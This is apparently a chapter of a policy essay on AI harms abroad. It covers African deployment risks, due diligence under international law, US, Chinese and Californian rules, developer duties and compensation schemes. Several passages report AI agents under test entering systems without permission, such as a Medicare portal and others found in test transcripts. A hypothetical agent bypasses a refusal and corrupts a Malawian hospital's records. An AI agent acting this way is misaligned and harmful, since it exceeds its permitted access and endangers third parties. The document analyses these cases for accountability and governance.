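An affected state gains little from shared documents if nobody measured the harms that matter to it. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) argues that African countries are in this position. Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps develop Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes model risks, which come from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which come from how institutions use it and what happens when it fails. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risks, such as deception or help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Orembo calls these concerns legitimate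 but says that more ordinary systems are already threatening people's livelihoods, such as credit scoring that shuts out informal workers and automated welfare decisions that nobody can appeal.

Orembo says that many safety policies take working courts, reliable electricity, data protection authorities and a strong press for granted. Where these are missing, a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm. A transparency report, for example, may change nothing in a country with neither journalists to read it nor a regulator to act on it. She therefore wants African institutions to produce their own evidence, perhaps through a regional safety institute under the African Union, since 54 national institutes are unlikely to be feasible.

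There is a good case for testing capabilities first. The worst harms that a powerful model makes possible could be sudden and very large, and they would reach Africa too, where many hospitals would find it harder to cope. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can undo the release. Capability tests are also efficient, because one good test is useful to every country. A model that can break into a server in London can break into the same kind of server in Lilongwe. A test of credit scoring in Nairobi, by contrast, may reveal little about credit scoring in Dakar. The developer also controls what its model can do, while a local bank or ministry usually decides how to use it. Some of Orembo's examples may not involve frontier models.

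Orembo argues that slow harms get corrected only if somebody notices them and has the power to act, and in the places she describes, often nobody does. This is a strong reply to people who would put capabilities first, who might also argue that deployment harms usually build up slowly enough to correct.

Tests for sudden and irreversible harms should probably take priority in the weeks before a release, but this does not justify leaving out tests for other harms. Some of these can be done without local institutions. Orembo cites the UN scientific panel's finding that AI systems have translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A developer could find such errors before release by paying a few fluent speakers to check medical phrases. The effects of credit scoring, however, do need local study. Capability tests are also of limited use in deciding standing, because they measure how much harm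 a model could do but give little indication of who would suffer it.

### Whom international organisations have counted

International organisations have been deciding who counts as affected for more than a century. The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, gives seats to trade unions and employers alongside governments. This works well for unionised workers but less well for street traders or domestic servants who have no union. The Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, has given people affected by those diseases seats on its decision-making bodies. Identifying them was fairly easy because a diagnosis shows who is ill. Climate negotiators have found it much harder to identify a single group of victims, and governments have kept control of the talks on loss and damage.

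The World Bank is the closest parallel to an AI developer, because each helps to decide who counts as affected by its own activities. When the Bank set up an Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints about its projects, it admitted groups from the borrowing country but excluded single individuals and people in other countries, such as a village downstream across the border. Later rules require borrowers to consult affected people early in a project, but the Bank's managers still have a lot of discretion over who qualifies. One proposed remedy, which AI developers could also adopt fairly easily, is to have independent specialists identify the affected people instead.

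People can also be left out unintentionally. Humanitarian programmes for survivors of wartime sexual violence have often missed men and boys, because the people who designed them had women and girls in mind.

### People who cannot speak for themselves

Some affected people will never answer an open call because they have no organisation, do not know they are at risk, or would be in danger if they spoke up. Charities often speak for them and sometimes misstate what they want. For years, adult-led organisations from rich countries told international bodies that childhood should be free of work. When organisations of working children from poorer countries began to attend the same meetings in the 1990s, many of them asked for recognition of some kinds of work and for a part in making the rules. The charities had not been reporting what these children wanted, though they may still have been right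 about what is good for children.

*International Non-Governmental Organizations, the All-Affected Principle, and Social Justice Organizations* describes a dilemma for international NGOs. Powerful outsiders can rarely help without gaining influence over matters that do not affect them. If they fund local organisations, they choose which ones survive, and those organisations come to share the funder's goals. Even a charity that only "amplifies" other people's voices has to choose which ones. Yet staying away may leave a problem unsolved, even one that the charity's own donors helped to cause.

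This dilemma would be acute if AI developers paid for the representation of affected people. A proxy is easier to trust if the people it speaks for can contradict it publicly and replace it. Where no organisation represents the affected people, the organisers could choose some of them by lot, for example fifty nurses and patients from hospitals with weak defences, and pay them for their time. A random sample is less likely to consist of people a funder already likes. But it would be small, and in a repressive country its members might not dare to say what they think.

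Future people cannot choose or correct anyone who speaks for them. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies on the long-term effects of their decisions, and a similar office could comment on frontier models. But both sides of the argument over AI can claim to speak for future people. One side can point to the diseases that faster progress might cure, and the other to the risk that nobody will be able to control the systems.

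A proxy for future people will be most convincing when it argues for keeping options open. A developer that withholds a model's weights can still publish them in ten years, but it cannot recall them once they are public. Even this argument is not decisive, because people whom the model could have helped might die during the delay.

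## What does a host state owe to people and states abroad?

Suppose a developer identifies a district hospital in Malawi as one of the parties its model endangers. That does not by itself oblige anyone to do anything for the hospital. International law puts few duties directly on companies, so parties abroad have to look first to the host state. Under the no-harm rule, a state must exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from causing significant harm to other states. It does not have to guarantee that such harm will never occur. The leading cases concern smelter fumes, sea mines and pulp mills, and lawyers disagree about how far they apply to software.

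### From smelter fumes to the climate

In the 1920s and 1930s, a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. The United States and Canada set up a tribunal, which ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, to cause serious injury to another state or the people in it. The tribunal ordered limits on the fumes and made Canada pay for proven damage. The precedent is slightly weaker than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed by treaty to arbitrate and had already promised to pay for earlier damage. The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of serious harm, which is harder to collect when the damage is to a computer network than when it is to trees.

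The *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949 is closer to the Medicare case. British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), a briefing from the UN's disarmament research institute, draws two conditions from the judgment. The state must know about the danger, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing the harm.

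From 1978 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to write general rules for activities that are lawful but dangerous. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the final stage of the negotiations, recounts them in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Developing countries, with the Bhopal gas disaster in mind, did not want to answer for dangers that only a foreign firm understood. At Bhopal, an American company controlled the chemical plant, and the Indian government had little means of discovering the risks. The same problem will arise if an agent built in California causes damage from a rented server in Kenya, because the United States is far better placed than Kenya to supervise the developer.

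The International Law Commission finished its articles on prevention in 2001. They require the state where an activity takes place to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm across the border, or at least to minimise the risk. They cover a low probability of disaster as well as a high probability of lesser harm, which suits frontier AI well. But the UN General Assembly only took note of the articles, and states have not made them a treaty. The articles therefore bind states only where they match customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it.

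Uruguay authorised mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing the two countries' joint commission. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duties to notify and negotiate. But Argentina had not proved that the mills caused significant damage, so the Court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy and awarded nothing more. It also confirmed that a duty to negotiate does not give the neighbour a veto.

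The ICJ went further in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm covers greenhouse gas emissions and applies to every state, including those that leave the climate treaties. A state can break this duty by failing to regulate private companies. The Court called the standard of care "stringent" but gave no concrete method for deciding whether a state has met it. Advisory opinions carry a lot of weight but do not bind states, and none of this one's findings concern AI. *In a general manner*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, says the opinion provides a legal framework for developing climate law further.

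### What reasonable care would involve

The articles and cases divide due diligence into more specific duties. If they applied to frontier AI, the host state would have to:

- know the risk, by finding out which tests and releases could seriously harm people abroad;
- authorise the dangerous ones in advance, instead of leaving the decision entirely to the developer;
- assess the likely harm before authorising, including harm to people who will never use the model;
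- notify the states likely to be affected, and share the technical information behind the assessment;
- consult them about precautions, such as repairing shared software before the release;
- supervise the developer afterwards, and warn other states without delay if an emergency occurs.

This is close to the Espoo procedure and would give an affected state the same standing, but it does not require both states to have joined a treaty.

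The duty to know matters most, because the others depend on it. No public evidence shows that the US government knew about OpenAI's June test before the agent entered the Medicare portal, so a claim that it should have warned Australia would probably fail on the *Corfu Channel* standard. The US position weakened after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, because any competent government could then foresee that agents under test might enter other people's computers. Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, argues in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) for closer analysis of what a state "ought to have known", and notes that a state's technological capability raises the standard. That would put the heaviest burden on the United States and China, which seems right, because they have the most expertise and the easiest access to the developers.

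Under the 2001 articles, a state that has given notice should wait up to six months for a reply before it authorises the activity. That wait would need to be shorter because, like long Espoo consultations, it would take too much of the time defenders have. A few days might be enough. The duty to warn in an emergency needs no such change. A warning would have helped Services Australia more than a consultation, provided the American government knew what OpenAI knew in August.

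### Must states already regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), legal scholars at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that host states have obligations to people and states abroad. They start from the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. They accept that nobody knows how likely this is, and that most experts who warn of it do not claim a high probability. They distinguish dangers that scientists agree are real, dangers that scientists accept as possible but cannot quantify, and dangers whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the last group.

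Druzin and colleagues then rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay could be irreversible. Environmental lawyers use it most, but Druzin and colleagues argue that it has become a general principle of international law and covers any threat to human existence. Finally, they invoke the human right to life. Human rights treaties forbid states to kill arbitrarily and oblige them to protect people from being killed by others. They argue that this right, combined with the precautionary principle, obliges states to regulate AI now. If they are right, the basic legal framework already exists and regulation does not have to wait for a new treaty.

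The step from precaution to a binding duty is the weakest in the argument. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact content is still debated, which makes it a poor basis for telling a government that it has broken the law. They also apply it to a danger whose existence is disputed, where the principle is hardest to limit. If such a dispute is enough to require regulation, states would have to regulate a great many speculative dangers. The size of the possible loss helps to distinguish AI from most of these, but it does not determine how much regulation is enough. The United States could reply that California regulates frontier developers, and the argument would provide little basis for judging whether California does so adequately.

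The right to life is also harder to apply to people abroad, because a state generally owes human rights only to people within its jurisdiction. International bodies disagree about when that includes people outside its territory. The UN Human Rights Committee said in 2018 that states should control companies on their territory whose activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on the lives of people elsewhere. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took a similar view of environmental damage in 2017. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to extend jurisdiction this far when young Portuguese people sued more than 30 states over climate change. The United States has long maintained that the main treaty on civil and political rights does not apply outside its territory. China signed that treaty in 1998 but has never ratified it.

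Even under the Human Rights Committee's wider view, the patient in Malawi would have to show that an attack on her hospital was a direct and foreseeable result of what the American government allowed. Extinction is simpler in one respect because it would kill Americans too. The US government would owe its own residents protection from it, and any regulation that followed would benefit foreigners without giving them standing.

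### Does the no-harm rule reach software?

The 2001 articles apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission's commentary uses the example of a weapons store. The articles cover the danger that the store explodes, but not the danger that somebody later uses the weapons in a war. An agent that escapes from a test and shuts down a foreign power station might resemble the explosion. A criminal's use of a released model to attack a hospital seems closer to the use of the weapons in a war. Copying statistical files from the Medicare portal has no obvious physical consequence.

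This is a strong objection to applying the articles to most AI harms, but a weaker one to the older rule. The judges in *Corfu Channel* referred to acts contrary to the rights of other states, without limiting these to pollution or explosions. Oyarzábal reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings for a duty of due diligence that extends beyond environmental harm and has a lower threshold. He warns that the Commission would have to explain how such a duty fits with the 2001 articles without undermining them.

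States may not have accepted a binding duty in cyberspace, even if the harm does not have to be physical. Under a voluntary norm that a UN group of government experts agreed on in 2015, a state should not let anyone use its territory to commit internationally wrongful acts with information technology if it knows about them. A second group explained in 2021 that a state knows of such an act if it is aware of it or another state has notified it in good faith, and that it does not have to monitor everything on its networks. The norm may also not cover an intrusion that a private company never intended, because internationally wrongful acts are breaches of duties that mostly bind states.

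Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, concludes that no binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace exists. He argues that the ICJ has never treated due diligence as a duty in its own right, but first identifies another rule and then asks how much care that rule requires. In *Corfu Channel*, that rule was the right of ships to pass through coastal waters, and in *Pulp Mills* it was the law on shared rivers and the environment. A due diligence duty in cyberspace would need a similar rule that applies there, and Kenny thinks scholars who claim to have found one are describing the law they would like.

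There is good evidence that many states agree with Kenny. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said publicly that they are not convinced such a binding rule exists. In its 2025 final report, the UN OEWG, a cybersecurity working group open to all member states, again called the agreed norms "voluntary, non-binding". According to Digital Watch, the EU, Switzerland and Canada were among those disappointed that the draft did not adequately reflect their discussions of due diligence. On the other side, ELAC, a research institute at Oxford, quotes a rule from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study by legal experts, that requires due diligence for cyber operations with serious consequences abroad. During the Covid-19 pandemic, EU members also called on all countries to exercise due diligence against malicious cyber activity from their territory.

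Kenny's account of what states have accepted is persuasive, but his reading of *Corfu Channel* seems too narrow. The Court based Albania's duty partly on "elementary considerations of humanity" and partly on an obligation it attributed to every state. Those reasons would also apply to a government that knows an AI agent is about to disable a foreign hospital and gives no warning. A duty to license models or assess every release is much harder to derive from them.

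The involvement of private firms is the weakest of the three objections. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states usually answer only for foreseeable harm. But due diligence exists largely to deal with private conduct, and under it a state answers for its own failure to act. A company owned the smelter at Trail, and the ICJ held Iran responsible for failing to protect American diplomats from the militants who seized the embassy in Tehran. After the events of July 2026, it would also be hard to call intrusions by agents under test unforeseeable.

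The length of the causal chain matters more when a state seeks compensation. The ICJ found in 2007 that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but ordered no compensation because nobody had shown that an attempt by Serbia to stop the massacre would have succeeded. A state seeking compensation for a cyberattack on its hospitals would face a similar question. The criminals might have used another model, and an update that the hospital never installed might have protected it. A claim would be most promising if an agent escaped from a test, the host state knew that the developer's precautions were poor, and people died. It would be much harder to win if people unconnected to the developer had misused a model whose weights were already public.

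### The Commission's new work on due diligence

The International Law Commission may reduce some of this uncertainty. On 30 May 2025 it added due diligence to its programme and appointed Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand lawyer, as special rapporteur, the member who prepares reports on a topic. Her first report, which the Commission debated in July 2026, reviews the concept's history since the nineteenth century and sets out questions for later work. The Commission has not published draft rules on the topic, and its official timeline, *Due diligence in international law* (2026), lists the outcome as "work in progress".

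The main question is whether the ICJ has allowed for a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or has confined due diligence to a standard of care attached to other rules. Kenny and his opponents disagree on this question, which the Cambridge Faculty of Law (2026) raises in its announcement of a lecture by Ridings. If the Commission finds a general duty, an affected state would no longer need a special rule for AI or cyberspace.

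Oyarzábal proposes separating three concepts. The no-harm rule would be the broad foundation. The duty of prevention would be its more detailed form in environmental law, with a threshold of significant harm and a requirement to assess projects. Due diligence would be the standard for judging whether a state had done enough. This is clearer than the case law, but under it the no-harm rule would apply to AI with few of the detailed duties. He also warns against applying environmental law as a general template, since some of its rules may not work in other fields. For example, the six-month wait for a reply would not.

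The work will probably be slow. The Commission took 23 years to produce the articles on prevention, and it dropped compulsory settlement of disputes because many members opposed it. It agreed only that a state could insist on impartial fact-finding. That would be useful for AI, since the affected state usually does not know what happened.

### Who can bring a claim, and where?

The injured state has the clearest right to invoke a breach. If an American AI agent disabled Malawi's hospitals, Malawi could demand that the United States stop the breach, promise not to repeat it and repair the damage. The hospitals and their patients would normally depend on their government to bring the claim, and a government that needs American aid might decide not to.

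States also have some duties to the international community as a whole, which lawyers call obligations *erga omnes*. If a state breaches one, any other state can demand an end to the breach and reparation for the victims, even if it was not harmed itself. In 2025 the ICJ included duties to protect the climate system among these obligations. A similar argument could be made for a failure of control that threatens everyone, because no country would be more injured than the rest until it was too late. But no court has accepted the argument for AI, and it fits poorly when the harm falls on one state, such as an intrusion into one ministry. On 30 July 2026 the International Law Commission decided to study how to identify these obligations and what follows from breaching them, with Masahiko Asada as special rapporteur.

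Individuals can rarely bring a claim against a host state themselves. Neither the United States nor China accepts individual complaints to the Human Rights Committee. A person can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights against the United States, but its recommendations do not bind the American government. Claims against the developer for compensation are a separate matter.

A state with a good claim would still struggle to find a court to hear it. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never given general consent. Both can veto action by the UN Security Council. An injured state may respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending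 a trade obligation. Countermeasures might help the EU somewhat, but if Malawi used them against the United States, they would probably harm Malawi more.

Proof is nearly as difficult. The developer holds the logs, the host state can probably order it to produce them, and the victim may not know that an AI system was involved. *Corfu Channel* helps a little. The Court said that a state's control of its territory does not prove that it knew what was happening there, but it let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the scene. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission. An affected government that broke into a developer's servers to collect evidence would risk the same finding.

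Small states have two inexpensive options. They can write to a host state and describe a specific danger, which makes it harder for that government to claim later that it did not know. They can also ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion on AI from the ICJ, which does not require American or Chinese consent. Vanuatu, a Pacific country of about 300,000 people, led the campaign that produced the Court's climate opinion. The Court took a little over two years to answer that request, so an opinion on AI would come too late for any particular model, but it could settle whether the general duty exists.

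### What the United States and China require

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit), but nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms include no duty to inform foreign governments or companies.

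The accord may still help people abroad if the auditors find dangerous tests and the firms stop them, but it is weak evidence of American due diligence. Pemmaraju writes that a state should have a permanent legal system and enough resources to meet its obligations, including suitable ways of monitoring hazardous activities. A voluntary promise that companies can drop does not meet that description, even if they keep it for now.

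State laws are firmer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Anyone in the world can read the frameworks, so foreigners get some general information. The incident reports are confidential, and the law provides for sharing them with Californian and federal authorities but does not mention foreign ones. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law when a developer fails to report an incident.

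The Medicare intrusion probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway. The definition includes a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An agent that quietly copies a foreign government's files falls well below this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, but those reports also go to a state office.

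China's rules are more demanding in some ways, but they are also domestic in focus. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for certain services, but they apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a company that develops a model there and offers it only to people abroad. The rules on humanlike AI services that took effect in July 2026 likewise protect users in China. Under separate rules, network operators must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the Chinese authorities, in some cases within hours.

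One Chinese rule could even prevent developers from warning people abroad about a software flaw. Since 2021, companies that learn of a flaw in their own network products have had to report it to the government within two days, and nobody may give details of an unpublished flaw to organisations abroad other than the product's supplier. Suppose a Chinese developer's model found a flaw in software that hospitals in Malawi use. The developer could tell the supplier but could not warn the hospitals directly until the flaw was public. Secrecy hinders attackers, but the Chinese government would be free to use what it had learned before the hospitals could repair anything.

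None of these arrangements gives a party abroad a right to be notified. California could create one for intrusions by requiring developers to notify the owner of any system their AI agents enter without permission, wherever that owner is. Its data breach law already requires companies to notify people whose personal information has leaked, but only if they live in California.

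## What do developers owe to people outside their home country?

A developer may owe something to people abroad even where no law requires it to warn them. Most of us owe a stranger on another continent only what everyone owes to everyone. A special obligation beyond that requires some link between a particular company and the people it puts at risk. The links usually proposed are that the company caused the risk, profits from it, can do most to reduce it, or holds power over the people exposed.

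### What ties a company to a stranger?

David Miller calls a special obligation to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". Dzah lists six links that can create this obligation in a thesis on Miller's theory, and Collins (2016) defines them in *Distributing States' Duties*. An agent may have helped to cause the situation or be to blame for it. It may have outcome responsibility, meaning that the situation results from its own choices even if it did nothing wrong. It may also benefit from the situation, be especially able to remedy it, or belong to the same community as those who suffer.

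Of the six links that can give someone a claim on a developer, only community favours people at home. Young (2005) writes in *Responsibility and Global Justice* that Miller confines duties of social justice to people who share a nation state. But the other five links can all cross a border, so even on Miller's view a patient in Malawi could have a claim on a developer in California.

The most obvious ground for a duty to people abroad is that developers cause the risk. Developers rarely intend harm, and some take great care, so blame will often be hard to establish. Outcome responsibility, which does not require blame, fits them better because a firm that trains a model to find flaws in software has chosen to create that ability.

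Profiting from a risk seems a better reason to make someone pay for the harm than to make them responsible for preventing it. A Norwegian pension fund with shares in a developer gains from the risk but cannot change the model. It is still unfair for a company and its investors to keep the gains from a risk while people who never agreed to it bear the losses.

Developers' ability to help is a strong reason to assign them responsibility. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) assumes that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, but also that their incentives differ from the public interest. Together, these assumptions support giving developers the work and having somebody check it. In *The Capacity to Aid*, the blogger Ballivian (2019) quotes Miller's worry that ability mixes up how effectively someone can help with how great a burden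 helping would be for them. A developer could fly engineers to Malawi to repair one hospital's computers, but a technician from Blantyre could do it for far less money. Only the developer, however, can change the model, and one change protects every hospital at once.

Sean Gray treats power over others as a reason to give them a say. Such power can also create duties before anything has gone wrong. Young reports a related argument by the philosopher Onora O'Neill that people who can do more to affect the conditions that make others vulnerable have greater obligations to them. Power mainly creates a duty to explain decisions and listen to objections, and money cannot replace either.

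### A developer, a cloud provider and a careless operator

Suppose a medical supplier in Singapore wants to know what African hospitals pay for dressings. It rents an agent from an American developer and runs it on an Irish cloud company's servers. An employee gets tired of approving the agent's requests and switches off the approval step. The agent bypasses a refusal, gets into a Malawian hospital's records and corrupts them, and the hospital cancels surgery for three days.

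The supplier is most to blame. The developer also helped cause the harm, particularly if its tests had shown that its agents bypass refusals. All three companies earn something from the agent, and the cloud company may earn the most. While the attack is under way, the cloud company can probably stop it fastest by shutting down the server. Afterwards, only the developer can make the model less likely to do the same for its other customers.

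On Dzah's reading, Miller gives the six links equal weight, so the links do not tell us whom the hospital should call. Brooks makes a more serious objection in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, arguing that under Miller's theory, states that cause suffering and are to blame for it may escape the duty to remedy it. In this example, the rich cloud company might pay for everything while the supplier carried on as before.

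We can avoid much of this problem by separating the duty to act from the duty to pay. The cloud company should cut off the agent, the developer should correct the model, and both should be able to recover their costs from the supplier. Collins defends something similar for states, arguing that the costs of a duty can be assigned according to the links that created it. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the developer should pay before the hospital does, because the developer helped create the risk and profited from it.

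Some harms occur even though no operator was careless. Young gives an example from the clothing industry, in which the American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which used a Filipino exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many small factories and people sewing at home. Each firm could blame someone else for the working conditions. Young calls the result structural injustice, in which many people pursue ordinary goals under accepted rules and together put large groups at risk of domination or deprivation. She argues that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to change it.

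Under Iris Marion Young's social connection model, responsibility is shared, concerns mainly the future, and can be met only through collective action. The ordinary liability model, by contrast, is used to identify who is at fault for past harm. A 2016 article, *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility*, explains that she meant a political responsibility rather than a moral or legal one.

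Young's model fits competition between developers well. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that each company moves faster than any of them thinks wise because none can slow the others. If so, developers owe it to people abroad to try to change the conditions they compete under, as well as to take care with their own products. But shared responsibility is an easy excuse. A developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's computer systems should not be able to blame the industry, so the model is best used alongside liability.

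### What the UN asks of companies

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) turn some of these ideas into instructions. They apply to every company, wherever it operates and whatever its own government requires. They ask each one to carry out human rights due diligence, a process inside the company that is separate from the state's duty of due diligence. The company should:

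- assess how its work harms people's rights or might do so;
- act on what it finds, with a budget and someone senior in charge;
- track whether the action worked, partly by asking the people affected;
- tell outsiders enough for them to judge its response.

The assessment must cover risks to people, which may differ from risks to the company. An attack on a Malawian hospital might barely affect a developer's sales or reputation, so an ordinary business risk review could miss it. A company that cannot address everything at once should start with the harms that are most severe or that would become irreparable if it delayed. A hospital shutdown would therefore come well before the copying of public statistics.

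Under the Principles, a company should hold "meaningful consultation with potentially affected groups", to a degree that suits its size and the nature of its work. It should carry out assessments before a new activity or a major decision, such as a product launch or a change of policy, and at regular intervals afterwards. Releasing a frontier model clearly qualifies, and so would removing an important safeguard. The company should consult people directly and allow for barriers such as language. If it can't, it should consult independent experts or human rights defenders who understand those people's situation. For Project Glasswing, for instance, Anthropic would have needed to consult organisations it left out, or someone who knew their defences.

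A company's duties after harm occurs depend on how it was involved. If it caused or contributed to the harm, it should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. If the harm is only linked to its services through a business relationship, it has no duty to provide a remedy, but it should use any influence it has over the company responsible. The Singaporean supplier would plainly owe the hospital a remedy. The developer probably would too if it had ignored its own test results. The cloud company might only have to press the other two, unless it had kept the agent running after a warning.

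Remedy can mean an apology, restoring what the victim lost, compensation, punishment, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. The Principles also ask companies to set up a complaints procedure that affected people know about, trust and can afford to use. If a developer's agent disabled a clinic's computers, a web form in English on the developer's site would not be enough, because the clinic's staff might be unable to open or read it.

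The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights create no new obligations in international law and leave legal liability to national law. Their commentary says that states generally need not regulate what their companies do abroad, though they may. But some governments have made parts of the Principles compulsory. Since 2017, France has required its largest companies to publish and carry out plans for preventing serious harm to human rights. The EU adopted a broader directive in 2024 but has since narrowed and postponed it.

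People abroad can also complain to a National Contact Point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The United States has one, which can offer mediation but cannot make a developer take part or pay.

### Whom are developers' promises made to?

Developers have made several promises that go beyond what the law requires. After it was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI said it would notify affected parties immediately. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still needed work.

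Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct for its models two days later and allowed six weeks for public comment. Under the code, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, expand its task without permission, adopt goals nobody gave it, or hide its reasoning from human auditors. These promises cover how the models will behave but do not specify what Microsoft will do if one of them misbehaves in, for example, a foreign hospital.

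Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a useful test for such commitments. A serious answer should name the person who decides, and give a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop the system. Somebody should already have used or tested that power. "Immediately" contains no number, and its effect depends heavily on when the duty begins. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If a duty to investigate had begun at the first suspicion, the company might have found the problem before its agent entered the Medicare portal in June. A better promise would be to warn the likely victim within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion, and to publish how often the company met that deadline.

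These evaluators, like those Australia's parliamentary committee proposed, would have access but, as far as the reports show, no power to stop a dangerous test. Foreign hospitals and governments would not choose the evaluators or have a right to their findings.

Developers already do some public reporting. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and found three intrusions, and later a fourth. Publishing the number of transcripts searched along with the number of intrusions is good practice because it helps outsiders judge how hard the company looked. But a report on a company's website may never reach the people whose systems were involved.

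People can benefit from a promise without being owed it. If you promise your brother that you will feed a neighbour's cat, the neighbour benefits, but you owe the promise to your brother. Developers have mostly made their promises to the public at large, to their own governments or to their customers. OpenAI's promise of notice comes closest to being owed to people abroad, because it names affected parties as the recipients, but people abroad still cannot enforce it.

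EU law goes further. Schuett and colleagues point out that the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This applies to American developers that offer such models in Europe, so they owe reports to a public body abroad. The requirement doesn't directly help Malawi, and even a European hospital depends on the AI Office to pass on the warning.

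A developer could fix much of this without waiting for a new law. It could sign an undertaking that any organisation whose systems its agents enter without permission may enforce in court, and that requires it to pay a fixed sum for each day of avoidable delay. Signing one would be a good test of how serious the company is about its promise, but no developer appears to have offered to, perhaps because its lawyers would object.

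### Who pays for damage abroad?

Even a prompt warning cannot help a hospital that has already lost its records. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) studies vaccines, financial crises and nuclear power to find ways to compensate people in other countries who are harmed by AI. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on sharing the losses from hazardous activities offer a more general model.

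| Model | Who pays | Must victims prove fault? | Limit | Who may claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covax vaccine scheme | Donors, through a charge on each dose | No | A fixed formula based on national income | People seriously injured by a Covax vaccine in 92 poorer countries and territories |
| US Price-Anderson Act, as passed in 1957 | The reactor operator's insurer, then the US government | No, in Tran's account | $50–65 million from insurance, then $500 million from the government | People harmed by an accident at a US reactor, including people abroad |
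| Paris Convention | The operator's insurer, then the reactor's home state, then member states jointly | No | At least €700 million, €500 million and €300 million | Mainly victims in member states |
| Vienna Convention | The operator's insurer, with state support | No | Each state sets its own | Mainly victims in member states |
| 2006 principles | The operator, then industry funds where they exist, then the host state | No | States may set one | Any person, company or state that suffers significant damage |

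The vaccine scheme is the easiest for victims to use. Patients with rare injuries could claim compensation without suing a foreign manufacturer or showing that it had been careless, and the scheme also worked in war zones and countries with weak courts. But its payment formula used income per head, so it paid far less for the same injury in Malawi than in a richer country. Donors and governments also had a strong reason to fund the scheme, since vaccination protects unvaccinated people too. Tran doubts that AI is a public good in the same sense, and warns that public funding could leave taxpayers with the losses while companies keep the profits.

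Nuclear law relies more on the industry's own money. Reactor operators must pay for accidents no matter who was at fault, and they generally remain liable even if terrorists attack the plant. This gives them a strong incentive to guard it and gives victims one company to claim against. The United States moved to this position gradually. The 1957 Act left fault largely to state law, and in 1966 Congress provided for operators to give up their main defences after serious accidents. Reactor owners have since replaced the government's layer of cover with a joint fund, to which all of them must contribute after a major accident. Frontier developers could set up a similar fund, which would give each of them a financial reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

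The Paris Convention also sets time limits for claims, generally ten years for property damage and thirty for personal injury. Ten years is probably enough for claims over a crashed hospital system, but it may be too short for harm that builds up unnoticed, such as the effects of years of bad medical advice.

Tran's financial example, the International Monetary Fund, is less helpful. The Fund can act quickly in a crisis without deciding who caused it. But its members provide the money, only member governments can borrow it, and they must repay it. A government could use such a loan to reopen its hospitals, but its taxpayers would eventually bear the loss.

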